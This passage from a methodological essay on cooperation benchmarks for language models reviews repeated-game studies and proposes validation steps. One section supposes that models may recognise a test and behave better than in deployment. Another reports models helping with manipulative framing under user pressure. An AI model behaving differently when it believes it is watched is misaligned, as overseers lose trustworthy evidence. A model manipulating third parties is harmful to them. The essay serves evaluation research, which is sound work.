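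That range describes groups of people, whereas repeated runs of one model are more like one person playing many times. A single person could easily cooperate in every round, so a score outside the range could still resemble a human's. A score inside it is also weak evidence of human-like play, since a simple learning algorithm that repeats whatever has worked well cooperated 42% of the time.

The public goods results are more informative because they follow behaviour over ten rounds. People typically start by contributing about half their money and end at around 15%. Eight of the eleven models with enough data started within 10 percentage points of the human starting level, but none ended within 10 points of the human final level. Seven finished higher than they began, three stayed level and one declined.

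Averaging can make models appear to match people when their behaviour differs. *Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024) repeated a Japanese experiment in which people cooperated less as the stakes rose. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated most in whichever game came first in the prompt and least in the last, whatever the stakes. Yet the average cooperation rates of GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro across all stakes were close to the human rate for the smallest stake. These models are long out of date, but averaging could mislead in the same way with any model.

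*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models adapted more slowly than people when an opponent switched strategy partway through a game.

### Reputation, strategy and emotion

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2, 2026) examines several responses at once in an adapted version of an earlier experiment with people. Each game lasted 20 rounds, with payoffs of (7, 5, 3, 2) and a cover story about investing in a green or a blue project.

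Before the game, the prompt described the other player's reputation as cooperative, competitive or unknown. The other player then followed one of two programmed strategies. The generous one always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. The extortionate one exploited its partner while cooperating just enough to keep the partner trying. After each round, the model saw a picture of a face. If the other player had exploited the model, for example, a cooperative face showed regret and a competitive one showed joy.

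The researchers ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o 39 times in each of the 18 conditions. They ran the newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, 10 times in each.

The reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with generous players and 18% with extortionate ones. They cooperated 62% of the time when the other player's reputation was good and 42% when it was bad. The faces did not significantly affect the models' average cooperation, but they did affect what the models expected the other player to do. The older models also responded to strategy and reputation, and they cooperated more when the faces looked cooperative.

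These effects are in the same direction as in people, but their sizes are hard to compare. The next table gives partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors.

| Player | Strategy | Reputation | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
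| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

People differ from one another much more than runs of the same model do, which adds variation that none of the three factors explains. A model could therefore have a much higher value than people even if the other player's strategy changed both cooperation rates by the same number of points. The table shows that models are more predictable than people, but not necessarily that they respond more strongly.

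The comparison is clearer in the last round, when defecting can no longer provoke retaliation. These are the cooperation rates with generous players, calculated from the printed counts.

| Player | Good reputation | Unknown | Bad reputation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57% | 53% | 47% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 87% | 67% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
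| Average of the three models | 62% | 56% | 43% | 54% |

Two of the three models never changed their choice, and the third, Gemini 3, responded to reputation far more strongly than people did. The average of the three still closely resembles human behaviour, including the response to reputation. A response is therefore better evidence than an average only if researchers check it separately for each model.

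### The harmony game

A model can defect because it weighed the payoffs or because it misread them. De Melo and colleagues tried to tell these apart with the harmony game, which keeps the two projects but removes the dilemma, because cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does. Each player gets 8 points if both cooperate, 7 if only one does, and 3 if both defect.

The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time. They had answered every comprehension question about the rules correctly, so the problem didn't show up in those answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once defected after reasoning that this guaranteed at least 7 points, when it could have earned only 3. The older models also kept responding to reputation and emotion, which should have made no difference. Trying to beat the other player can't explain the defections, because both players get the same score in every outcome.

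All three reasoning models cooperated in every round. An unconditional cooperator would also pass this test, but these models mostly defected against extortionate players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Together, the two results suggest that the models were responding to the payoffs.

The reasoning models played only one harmony game in each condition, compared with five for each older model. A model that never defected in 18 games could still have a true defection rate of up to about 15%.

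The improvement may not come from reasoning itself, because the newer models also differ in training and size. With reasoning effort set to its minimum, the models still cooperated almost every time. The one exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which defected after four defections by the other player. Its stated reason was to change the other player's behaviour. Punishing another player at a cost to oneself can make sense in a repeated game, so even a defection in the harmony game doesn't always mean that a model misunderstood the payoffs.

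### What models remember from training

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may repeat a familiar answer instead of working from the payoffs in the prompt.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by disguising the game in stages. When the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger of the four models cooperated close to 100% of the time, even after the payoffs changed. When the moves were renamed Circle and Square, all four models switched to mixing the two inconsistently. In one model, presenting the same payoffs as a neutral task raised cooperation from 2% to 100%.

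The effects are large, but each condition had only a few runs per model. The word "cooperate" has a friendly meaning outside the game, so the switch to shapes doesn't show that the models recognised the game. The jump from 2% to 100% is better evidence that they did, although the first prompt in the series also stated the game's equilibrium, and removing that hint could have contributed.

Another approach is to change a familiar game so that the well-known answer becomes wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally, both players get nothing after a rejection, and people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40.

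One of the twelve models, DeepSeek's R1-Distill, did this almost perfectly. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, losing a few points each time. Its cutoff was close to the usual human limit, which is the clearest sign of a remembered answer. Other models failed in ways that memory doesn't explain. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. R1-Distill was the only reasoning model in the group, so its success may be due to something other than reasoning.

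Familiarity also seems to affect how at least some models play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bin Tareaf found that 3 of 10 models defected in the final round even though the ending gave them no incentive to do so.

*CHBench* (2025), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, argues that familiarity with well-known games is less of a problem. Each game is a whole class of games with many possible payoffs, so on this view models can't have learned the answers in training. The argument would be more convincing if benchmarks used unusual payoffs, but the example printed in *CHBench* uses the most familiar set, 5, 3, 1 and 0.

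A better safeguard is to include games where recalling a familiar strategy gives a different answer from calculating the best one. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) labels its test cases by whether a familiar strategy is the best one, so it can score the two kinds separately.

### Whether models recognise a test

A model might also realise that it is in an experiment and behave better than it would in real use. It could easily suspect this in a cooperation benchmark, because few real tasks consist of choosing between two letters for points. De Melo and colleagues told the models that they could win money in a lottery, as the human participants could, but the prizes had no consequences for a model.

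No published experiment appears to measure how often models playing repeated games suspect they are being tested, or how much this suspicion changes their cooperation. For now, the idea that it raises or lowers their scores is a conjecture.

The nearest evidence is about whether a model recognises the type of game it is playing. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model as it played a Prisoner's Dilemma that the prompt never named. The study estimated which words the model's internal activity made it likely to produce. Words such as "strategy", "behavior" and the Chinese for "some players" kept appearing, which suggests that the model recognised that it was playing an economic game.

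This observation doesn't show how often models recognise an economic game. The prompt described a repeated game with payoffs, so a model would need to recognise an economic game to play it well. A model could also recognise one without suspecting that it is being evaluated.

Asking models whether they suspect a test may not settle the question either. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's strategy, from a model's internal activity. In four of five tests, the classifiers were more accurate than the model's own answers. A model could similarly fail to report that it recognises a test.

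### Do game scores predict performance in teamwork?

The strongest evidence of a link between games and other tasks comes from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026). In this study, 41 open models played six group games, none of them the Prisoner's Dilemma. The same models then worked in teams that analysed data and wrote a scientific report while sharing a limited budget. Another language model graded each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

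The table shows how each grade changed when a game measure rose by one standard deviation, with the other game measures and several measures of general ability held constant.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the lowest effort limits everyone | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Larger contributions to a public good | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
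| Taking more from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be zero) |
| Taking more when players can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Taking more from a shared pool for team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

The paper concludes that game behaviour robustly predicts team performance, but more cooperative models didn't always do better. Models that gave more in the public goods game, the game most like the cooperation benchmarks in earlier sections, wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

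Kumar and colleagues put most weight on the last row, the only one with the same sign throughout. They interpret it as evidence that saving shared resources helps a team. In that game, however, players have to take from the pool to produce anything. If all ten take the same whole number of units, the group succeeds only if each takes at least 6. Taking less can therefore make the group fail, so the measure doesn't clearly separate selfish players from cooperative ones.

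The regression results are also less certain than they look. The two common-pool measures come from nearly the same game, yet the regression gives them large, opposite effects on quality. This often happens when a regression includes two closely related measures. The regression covers 3,473 combinations of model and condition, but the game scores come from only 41 models, and it uses 11 traits of each model. It has no term for other differences between models, so its uncertainty ranges are probably too narrow.

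The outcome is also the quality of a report, not how the agents treated each other. A team could write a good report even if one agent used most of the budget. The paper describes the results as associations and doesn't claim that cooperative tendencies caused better work.

### Agents under pressure

*Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, August 2026) examines conduct more directly. It tested seven models on ten invented local disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter. In one condition, the user wanted a strong but honest statement for one side. In another, the user wanted the sharpest framing, with brief caveats and less space for the opposition's concerns.

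Under this subtle pressure, the average score for helping with manipulation rose by 1.17 points on a five-point scale, and the score for preserving other people's objections fell by 1.67. Five of the seven models scored at least 4.5 for preserving objections when asked for an honest statement, so lack of ability doesn't explain their lower scores under pressure. Shah and colleagues therefore distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do when a user pushes it.

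Part of the drop comes from following instructions, since the user asked for less room for the other side. The study is also a pilot, and its main judge was itself a Claude model. In a cruder keyword check, the share of answers that mentioned all four affected groups also fell, from 83% to 41%.

A third condition openly asked the models to create false consensus by making it sound as though reasonable people already agreed. The models' ranking changed considerably. Claude Haiku had the worst manipulation score under subtle pressure, 2.6, but the best under open pressure, 1.0, because it refused or redirected every request. Gemma 4B's score rose from 2.2 to 4.0. If changing only the type of pressure reorders the models, it would be risky to predict their behaviour from a two-move game played for points.

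Shah and colleagues report no scores from games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, so their results can't show whether models that cooperate in that game resist this pressure better. No published study appears to correlate scores from simple payoff-table games with how agents behave in negotiation or under pressure. Affonso's comparison, described earlier, found little connection between cooperation and demands in bargaining games, but it covered only behaviour in games.

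### How far a simple game can reach

The best argument for simple games is that they give researchers more control. In a game against a fixed opponent, a researcher can calculate the best move and see where a model went wrong, whereas in a real negotiation nobody may know which offer was best.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured how likely their model was to choose the best move before and after it reasoned. Against an opponent that always cooperated, reasoning raised this probability from 27% to 83%. Against tit-for-tat, it fell from 71% to 35%, often because the model abandoned a correct guess about its opponent while reasoning. These effects would be much harder to find in an open-ended task.

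Simple games are also quick to run. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, a full set of six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the scientific task. However, a quick test is useful for choosing models only if its scores correlate reliably with how the models perform in the work itself.

Results from the game may not generalise, because it leaves out much of what makes cooperation difficult elsewhere. An agent in a local dispute can be uncooperative by omitting a fact or making an objection seem unimportant, whereas a player in the game can only choose between two moves. The agent also has to decide whose interests to serve, while the game's prompt usually tells the model to maximise its own points.

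The same doubt applies to people, whose everyday reputations barely predicted their play in the Stanford experiment on the game's name.

Simple games are better for ruling out explanations of a model's behaviour than for predicting what it will do elsewhere. In the harmony game, cooperating always earns a player more, so if a model often defects, its cooperation rate can't be attributed to sound strategic reasoning. But a model that does cooperate has shown only that it can recognise an obvious advantage, which is little evidence of what it would do for an employer who wanted to hide an advantage.

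## How to validate a repeated-game benchmark

Most of the faults described so far have a known check, and the order of the checks matters. For example, if a parser misreads answers, comparing two wordings may only show which one produces answers the parser reads more accurately. No published scheme covers everything a cooperation benchmark needs, but one designed for simulations of social behaviour covers much of it.

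### TRAILS and the audit card

In May 2026, Ye and colleagues proposed TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations), a list of things researchers can vary to test whether a finding still holds. It separates changes in how a simulation is presented to the model (representation) from changes to the simulation itself (design). The examples here apply these categories to repeated games.

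| Part | Category | Example in a repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Format | persona in prose or bullets |
| | Instruction hierarchy | goal before or after the rules |
| | Linguistic framing | "partner" or "opponent" |
| | Context representation | past rounds as a table or as sentences |
| | Interaction sequencing | which player the program asks first |
| Design | Model substrate | model version, randomness setting |
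| | Agent specification | the player's goal |
| | Internal state and cognition | whether the model reflects between rounds |
| | Memory and temporality | history window |
| | Interaction protocol | whether players can send messages |
| | Intervention design | when a mediator steps in |
| | Environment structure | who meets whom |
| | Population and scale | number of players, mix of models |

The Social Simulation Audit Card, which Ye and colleagues set out in full in October 2026, applies this list to a particular claim in five steps. First, researchers state the claim and what would count as preserving it. Second, they separate the planned changes that matter to the claim, because they have a counterpart in human life or theory, from those that shouldn't matter. Third, before looking at results, they record the baseline, the alternatives, what stays fixed, the models, the number of runs,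 the tolerance and the categories they will leave untested. Fourth, they report the size and uncertainty of each effect. Fifth, they give a verdict.

A claim is "robust" if it survives every change tested and "scope-limited" if it holds only under some of the relevant conditions. It is "implementation-sensitive" if an irrelevant choice overturns it, and "inconclusive" if there is too little evidence to judge.

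Ye and colleagues applied the card to the claim that copies of GPT-5.2 cooperate stably. They judged the claim implementation-sensitive because of the effect of persona layout. History format changed cooperation by up to 6.2 points, and they wrote that the verdict there depends on the tolerance, but they did not specify a tolerance.

The scheme has several gaps when applied to games. It deliberately leaves out measurement and scoring, and no category covers payoffs or the chance of another round. It also lists the history window in both halves, under presentation and under design. In a repeated game the window belongs under design, because it changes what a player can respond to.

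The card's most serious gap is that it has no responsiveness checks, so a model that cooperates no matter what happens would receive the verdict "robust" for stable cooperation. The ten steps below keep the card's advance registration and add the missing checks.

### 1. State the claim

Authors should write down the claim, its conditions and a result that would refute it. The claim might be "Model A cooperates at least 15 points more than model B in two-player dilemmas with an 80% chance of another round, under any neutral wording." If no result could refute the claim, the remaining steps can't test it. Authors should publish all of this with a date, along with the tolerance for each invariance check. If a later step fails, they should narrow the claim and keep the tolerance unchanged.

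### 2. Solve the game that the program runs

A paper's description of its benchmark may not match the code. Researchers can run scripted strategies against each other in the actual program and compare the points with hand calculations. They should then use the rules in the code to work out the equilibria, the cooperation thresholds and the best reply to each fixed opponent, and check every sentence of the prompt against those rules.

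Pechon-Elkins and Chun found three faults of this kind. In their bluffing game, the original target was based on a strategy that wasn't an equilibrium of the game they had run, because a player could gain about 1.05 points a round by abandoning it. In a clue-giving game, a message told both players they would get a point, but the program gave it to only one. A word-matching game always gave both players the same score, so every match was a draw and the game couldn't rank the models.

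The report should include the rules as coded and the game's solution. If the error is only in the paper, researchers can redo the comparison with theory using the existing data, but they have to run the games again if the prompt misled the models.

### 3. Check comprehension

The quiz should cover facts in the log, the points from each pair of moves, and which of two plans earns more against a named opponent. Researchers should give it in a separate conversation from the game, because the questions could change how a model plays. They should report the results for each model and each wording, since a model's confusion about a wording can look like a change in its cooperativeness.

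A model's cooperation rate can't be evidence of a preference unless the model scores well. A high score isn't enough on its own, because some models in Huynh and colleagues' shared-risk game identified the better plan but didn't follow it.

### 4. Mask invalid moves

Researchers should report the share of moves that came from a readable answer for every model and condition, and set the lowest acceptable share before the games start. They should also calculate the cooperation rate twice, counting every missing move first as cooperation and then as defection. If a claim holds in only one calculation, the benchmark can't support it, and researchers should fix the software or the token limit and run the games again.

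### 5. Run invariance checks

*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines two versions as the same game if each move in one can be matched with a move in the other so that every combination of moves gives the same payoffs in both. Versions with new names, layouts or cover stories can meet this definition. Versions with rescaled payoffs don't, although theory treats them as equivalent, so their results need to be reported separately.

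They also propose a robustness score, which is 1 if a model makes its choices in the same proportions under every wording and 0 if two wordings lead to completely opposite choices. They apply it to the old models in Lorè and Heydari's 2024 study, using rates they read off the published charts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 8.7% of the time in a business story and 32.3% in a story about friends. Those rates give a score of about 0.94, which makes a change of almost 24 percentage points look negligible, so researchers should also report the change in percentage points.

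A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two wordings are equivalent. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported that telling their public goods game as a story didn't significantly alter the main behaviours, but they ran the story version only once per model. With the story, the share of o1-mini's contributions that were low fell from 69% to 46%.

Passing should require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within the tolerance. If a model's cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 35 points between games, roughly what GPT-5.2 showed with the bulleted persona, researchers would need about 95 games per wording to bring a 95% interval within ±10 points, even if the two wordings produced identical averages. With a standard deviation of 10 points, they would need eight games per wording.

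Benchmark designers should leave some of the wordings unused until the end. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 versions of each of seven one-shot games and varied the payoffs within each version. They used some of the versions to fit a formula that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs, then applied it to a version they had held back. They compared its predictions with those of a formula fitted to the held-back version itself. The distance between the two sets of predictions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries, 0.46 for the public goods game and 0.53 for the trust game.

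This method lets behaviour vary with the payoffs and penalises only variation that comes from the wording. Chance alone will keep the estimated distance above zero, so benchmark designers should also calculate the distance between random halves of the data from a single wording, as a baseline.

A failed check means that the score depends on the wording as well as the model, but it doesn't prove that the model plays badly. Dong and colleagues argue that a model whose choices depend on irrelevant wording must choose worse under at least one version, but their proof assumes a single best way to choose. Repeated games often have several equilibria, so a model could play different but equally defensible equilibria under different wordings.

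### 6. Run responsiveness checks

GPT-3.5 was the most consistent of the three models that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues examined, so an invariance check alone would have ranked it first. But in a game where cooperating always earns more, it cooperated only 19% of the time in the business story and 43% in the story about friends.

A good responsiveness check uses settings on opposite sides of a threshold. With payoffs of (5, 3, 1, 0), a continuation probability of 0.3 is below both thresholds from game theory, and 0.9 is above both. Other useful contrasts are a known versus an unknown ending and a generous versus an exploitative partner. The harmony game, where only one move makes sense, is also useful.

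Researchers should state in advance how they expect a change in the game to affect cooperation, and where that expectation comes from. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that public goods cooperation rose with the multiplication factor in all three models and in both English and Vietnamese, and calls this consistent with theory. But in a single round, a selfish player should give nothing at any factor below the number of players. The expectation that people give more when giving is more productive comes largely from experiments.

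The report should give the cooperation rate at each setting and compare it with a simple baseline. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that in their bluffing game, a model's own average bluffing rate predicted its new choices at least as well as any of the game-theoretic predictions they tried. If knowing the payoffs doesn't improve predictions of a model's moves, there is little reason to call those moves strategic. The comprehension results can then help show whether the model ignored the incentives or didn't understand them. Either way, the score can still describe how the model acts under that prompt.

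### 7. Use a declared panel of opponents

Every model should face the same opponents, described the same way in the prompt and weighted the same way in the overall score. A useful panel would include a constant cooperator, a constant defector, tit-for-tat, and a player that defects only in round 4. This last opponent distinguishes strategies that often look identical. An unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating after the defection, tit-for-tat defects only in round 5, and grim trigger defects from round 5 to the end.

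Researchers should report results separately for each opponent and give self-play its own column, because in self-play the partner changes with the model. If the ranking of two models depends on the opponent, the benchmark does not show that either is more cooperative in general.

### 8. Repeat across games

A benchmark needs more than one game to show that a tendency is general. Games differ greatly in how hard it is to cooperate. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, play came close to the best outcome for the group 64% of the time in a game where the lowest effort limits everyone's payoff, but only 0.5% of the time in a common-pool game. An average over games depends on which games are included, so all models need to play the same set.

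Before running anything, researchers should define the cooperative move in each game and choose a common scale for the scores. They should publish the result for each game next to the average. If a model cooperates in some games but not in others, that pattern is the main finding, and the average adds little.

### How many wordings and games are enough

Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, offers a way to answer this. It divides the variation in scores by source and calculates how much each source would matter under a different design. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies it to tests of language models. For a comparison of models on cooperation, a simple version is

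reliability = V<sub>M</sub> / (V<sub>M</sub> + V<sub>MW</sub>/n<sub>W</sub> + V<sub>MG</sub>/n<sub>G</sub> + V<sub>R</sub>/N).

V<sub>M</sub> is the variance between models in their true average cooperation. V<sub>MW</sub> is the model-by-wording variance, which is large when a new wording raises some models' scores and lowers others'. V<sub>MG</sub> is the corresponding model-by-game variance. V<sub>R</sub> is the residual variance between runs, where a run is one complete play of a game. The design has n<sub>W</sub> wordings, n<sub>G</sub> games and N total runs per model.

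In an invented example with cooperation measured from 0 to 1, the variances are 0.04 for models, 0.03 for model-by-wording, 0.05 for model-by-game and 0.02 for the residual.

| Wordings | Games | Runs per combination | Total runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 60 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 30 | 0.73 |
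| 5 | 6 | 10 | 300 | 0.74 |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.002). Increasing the number of runs from 10 to 1,000 removes nearly all of the 0.002 but doesn't change the 0.03 or the 0.05. Thirty runs spread over five wordings and six games are far better than 1,000 runs of one wording in one game.

A reliability of 0.74 means that if another team drew five new wordings and six new games from the same pool, its scores would correlate at about 0.74 with the originals. This is still too low to distinguish models with similar scores. Two models would have to differ by about 33 points before a 95% interval for their difference excluded zero. With one wording, one game and 10 runs, they would have to differ by about 79 points.

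Messing shows the same effect in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Intervals based on a single prompt and a single AI judge should have contained the true value 95% of the time. They did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the result for that prompt and judge.

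### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the wordings and games as random draws from the pool the claim covers. Five paraphrases by one author may be much more alike than the wordings in that pool, in which case the true reliability is lower than the formula gives.

The wordings must also measure the same thing. Messing requires them to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring. One of the five prompts in a multiple-choice test failed this requirement because it didn't ask for a letter, and many of its answers were cut off. Prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score without that prompt, but would have accounted for 70% if he had kept it and marked the cut-off answers wrong. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) is less strict and treats plain and step-by-step prompts as samples from one pool. Messing's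 rule is safer for measuring cooperation because written reasoning can change how a model plays.

The simple formula also leaves out combined effects, such as a wording that changes one model's behaviour in only one game. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that the effect of payoff size depended on both the model and the language. If such effects exist, more runs of the same combinations won't remove them. The formula has no term for opponents either, so the result holds only for the declared panel of opponents.

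The formula also assumes that wording variance is the same for every model, although persona layout affected GPT-5.2 far more than DeepSeek-V3.2. Reliability also depends on which models are in the sample. If the variance between models were 0.10 instead of 0.04, the first design in the table would have a reliability of 0.55 without measuring any individual model better.

Researchers can estimate the variances from a pilot that runs every combination at least twice, but a pilot with few models gives a poor estimate of V<sub>M</sub>. With five models, the 95% interval for a variance extends from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate.

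Finally, the formula applies to comparisons between models, not to levels. A wording that raises every model's score by 10 points leaves their differences intact but makes each rate wrong by 10 points. For a claim such as "the model cooperates 70% of the time", the denominator also needs the overall wording and game variances, divided by the numbers of wordings and games respectively. If these variances were 0.01 and 0.02, reliability in the last row would fall from 0.74 to 0.67. In practice, levels can be much less reliable than comparisons. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models rated texts on thirteen measures, and their average gave reliable rankings for most measures but reliable levels for fewer than half.

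### Testing whether the order of models holds

Rank stability should be tested separately from reliability, because reliability summarises all the models at once. A common measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 25 models there are 300 pairs, so a tau of 0.8 means that the two rankings order 30 pairs differently.

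Researchers can split the wordings into two random halves, rank the models on each half, calculate tau between the two rankings, and repeat this for many splits. They should also calculate tau between repeated runs of the same wordings. If tau is 0.85 between reruns and 0.80 between different wordings, most of the instability is due to chance. If it is 0.95 between reruns and 0.50 between different wordings, much of the ranking depends on the wording. The same test works for games and opponents.

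An overall tau doesn't show which models changed rank. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models with several versions of its prompts. Changing the prompt typically shifted a model's overall score by only about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. But models in the middle of the table moved several places, because their scores were 0.01 or 0.02 apart.

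It is therefore better to test each pair of models by resampling the wordings, games and runs many times and reporting how often model A scores above model B. If the order holds in fewer than, say, 95% of the resamples, the table should show a tie. This method still understates the uncertainty, because resampling five wordings can't show how the models would score on a very different sixth.

More tests of this kind would probably leave many leaderboards with fewer clear differences between models. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks. The published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After he allowed for differences in the software that runs the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

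### 9. Compare with an outside criterion

Before looking for evidence outside the games, researchers should check whether models' scores correlate across cooperation games, and why. Models that cooperate in one game may cooperate in another because they are disposed to cooperate, or because more capable models understand both games better. To separate these explanations, researchers need a measure of competence that involves no conflict of interest, such as the comprehension quiz or a pure coordination game.

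Let r<sub>12</sub> be the correlation between two cooperation games across models, and r<sub>1C</sub> and r<sub>2C</sub> their correlations with competence. The correlation that remains once competence is held constant is

(r<sub>12</sub> − r<sub>1C</sub>r<sub>2C</sub>) / √[(1 − r<sub>1C</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>2C</sub>²)].

If scores on the two games correlate at 0.60 and each correlates at 0.70 with competence, controlling for competence reduces the correlation between the games to 0.22, so competence explains most of the agreement. If each correlates at 0.30 with competence, the correlation only falls to 0.56. With 25 models, the 95% interval around 0.22 would run from about −0.21 to 0.57, so this test needs many models, preferably from different developers. If the measure of competence is noisy, controlling for it will remove too little of its effect.

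Kumar and colleagues included a maths score in their analysis of how close 41 models came to the best outcome for the group. The score had no clear effect, but larger models came closer. The researchers conclude that cooperative disposition is distinct from general ability. The maths result supports this, but one maths score is a narrow measure of ability, and model size may reflect abilities that it misses.

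The outside criterion should be a behaviour that the claim mentions, such as whether an agent tells a negotiating partner about a problem or leaves enough of a shared budget for others. General success at a task is a poor criterion because it depends heavily on ability. Researchers should choose the criterion first, test whether the game score predicts it better than competence alone does, and repeat the test on models not used in the first analysis. If the score doesn't improve the prediction, it may still describe play in games accurately, but it gives no grounds for choosing an agent.

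### 10. Rerun for each model version

Validation doesn't carry over to the next version of a model, which may be sensitive to something that didn't affect its predecessor. Researchers should record the exact version, date and settings, and keep the transcripts in case the developer withdraws the model.

A new model version needs the comprehension, validity, invariance and responsiveness checks again before its score goes into the table. If the benchmark has also changed, at least one old model has to play the new edition, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the models or the test changed. Keeping some wordings private makes it less likely that later models have learned them in training.

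### Which claims need which checks

| Claim | Steps needed | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts this way under this prompt | 1–4 and 7 | enough runs for a narrow interval |
| It has a general disposition to cooperate | 1–8 | reliability calculated for levels |
| It is more cooperative than another model or generation | 1–8 for both, and 10 | the order of the two holds across wordings, games and opponents |
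| Deployed agents built on it will behave the same way | 1–10 | an outside criterion from similar work, with similar instructions and tools |

Authors can easily make a stronger claim than they intend. Affonso describes the results for 25 models as "strategic personalities", which is a claim about dispositions. The study covers a wide range of games, which is good evidence for step 8, but it used only one plain wording, so step 5 is missing. A claim about how the models play under that wording would not need step 5.

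Ye and colleagues also ask for modest checks when a simulation only suggests hypotheses, stronger ones when it is meant to explain a mechanism, and the strongest when it informs policy. A study explicitly presented as preliminary can therefore skip most of these steps.

### Objections

A full validation would fit within the number of games that Affonso planned for the nine frontier models. Five wordings, six games and four opponents make 120 combinations for each model. Affonso's plan came to about 367 games per model, enough to play every combination three times, and much of the gain comes from the first run of each combination. Messing found similar diminishing returns on a safety benchmark. Three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost, while a design that cost 120 times as much cut it by only a further 5%. Human work, such as checking the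 stories, solving the games and finding a good outside criterion, doesn't get cheaper.

Any set of wordings is arbitrary, but using only one is the most arbitrary choice and leaves room for selective reporting. With the invented model-by-wording variance of 0.03, a researcher who tried five wordings and published only the most cooperative result would inflate a model's score by about 20 points on average. Choosing the wordings in advance prevents this, and asking a second team to write some of them tests whether the first team's set was too narrow. Kinds of wording that neither team thought of remain untested.

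The hardest objection to answer is that averaging hides real differences between contexts. According to the rates that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues recovered, GPT-4 never cooperated in the business version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated 98.7% of the time in the version about friends. The 49% average describes neither version, and reporting only that average would leave out the benchmark's most useful result.

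The solution is to average scores only over changes that should make no difference, such as layout and the names of the moves, and to report a separate score for each context that might matter. People will disagree about some cases, such as calling the other player a "partner". Publishing the score for every wording lets readers who disagree recalculate the averages.
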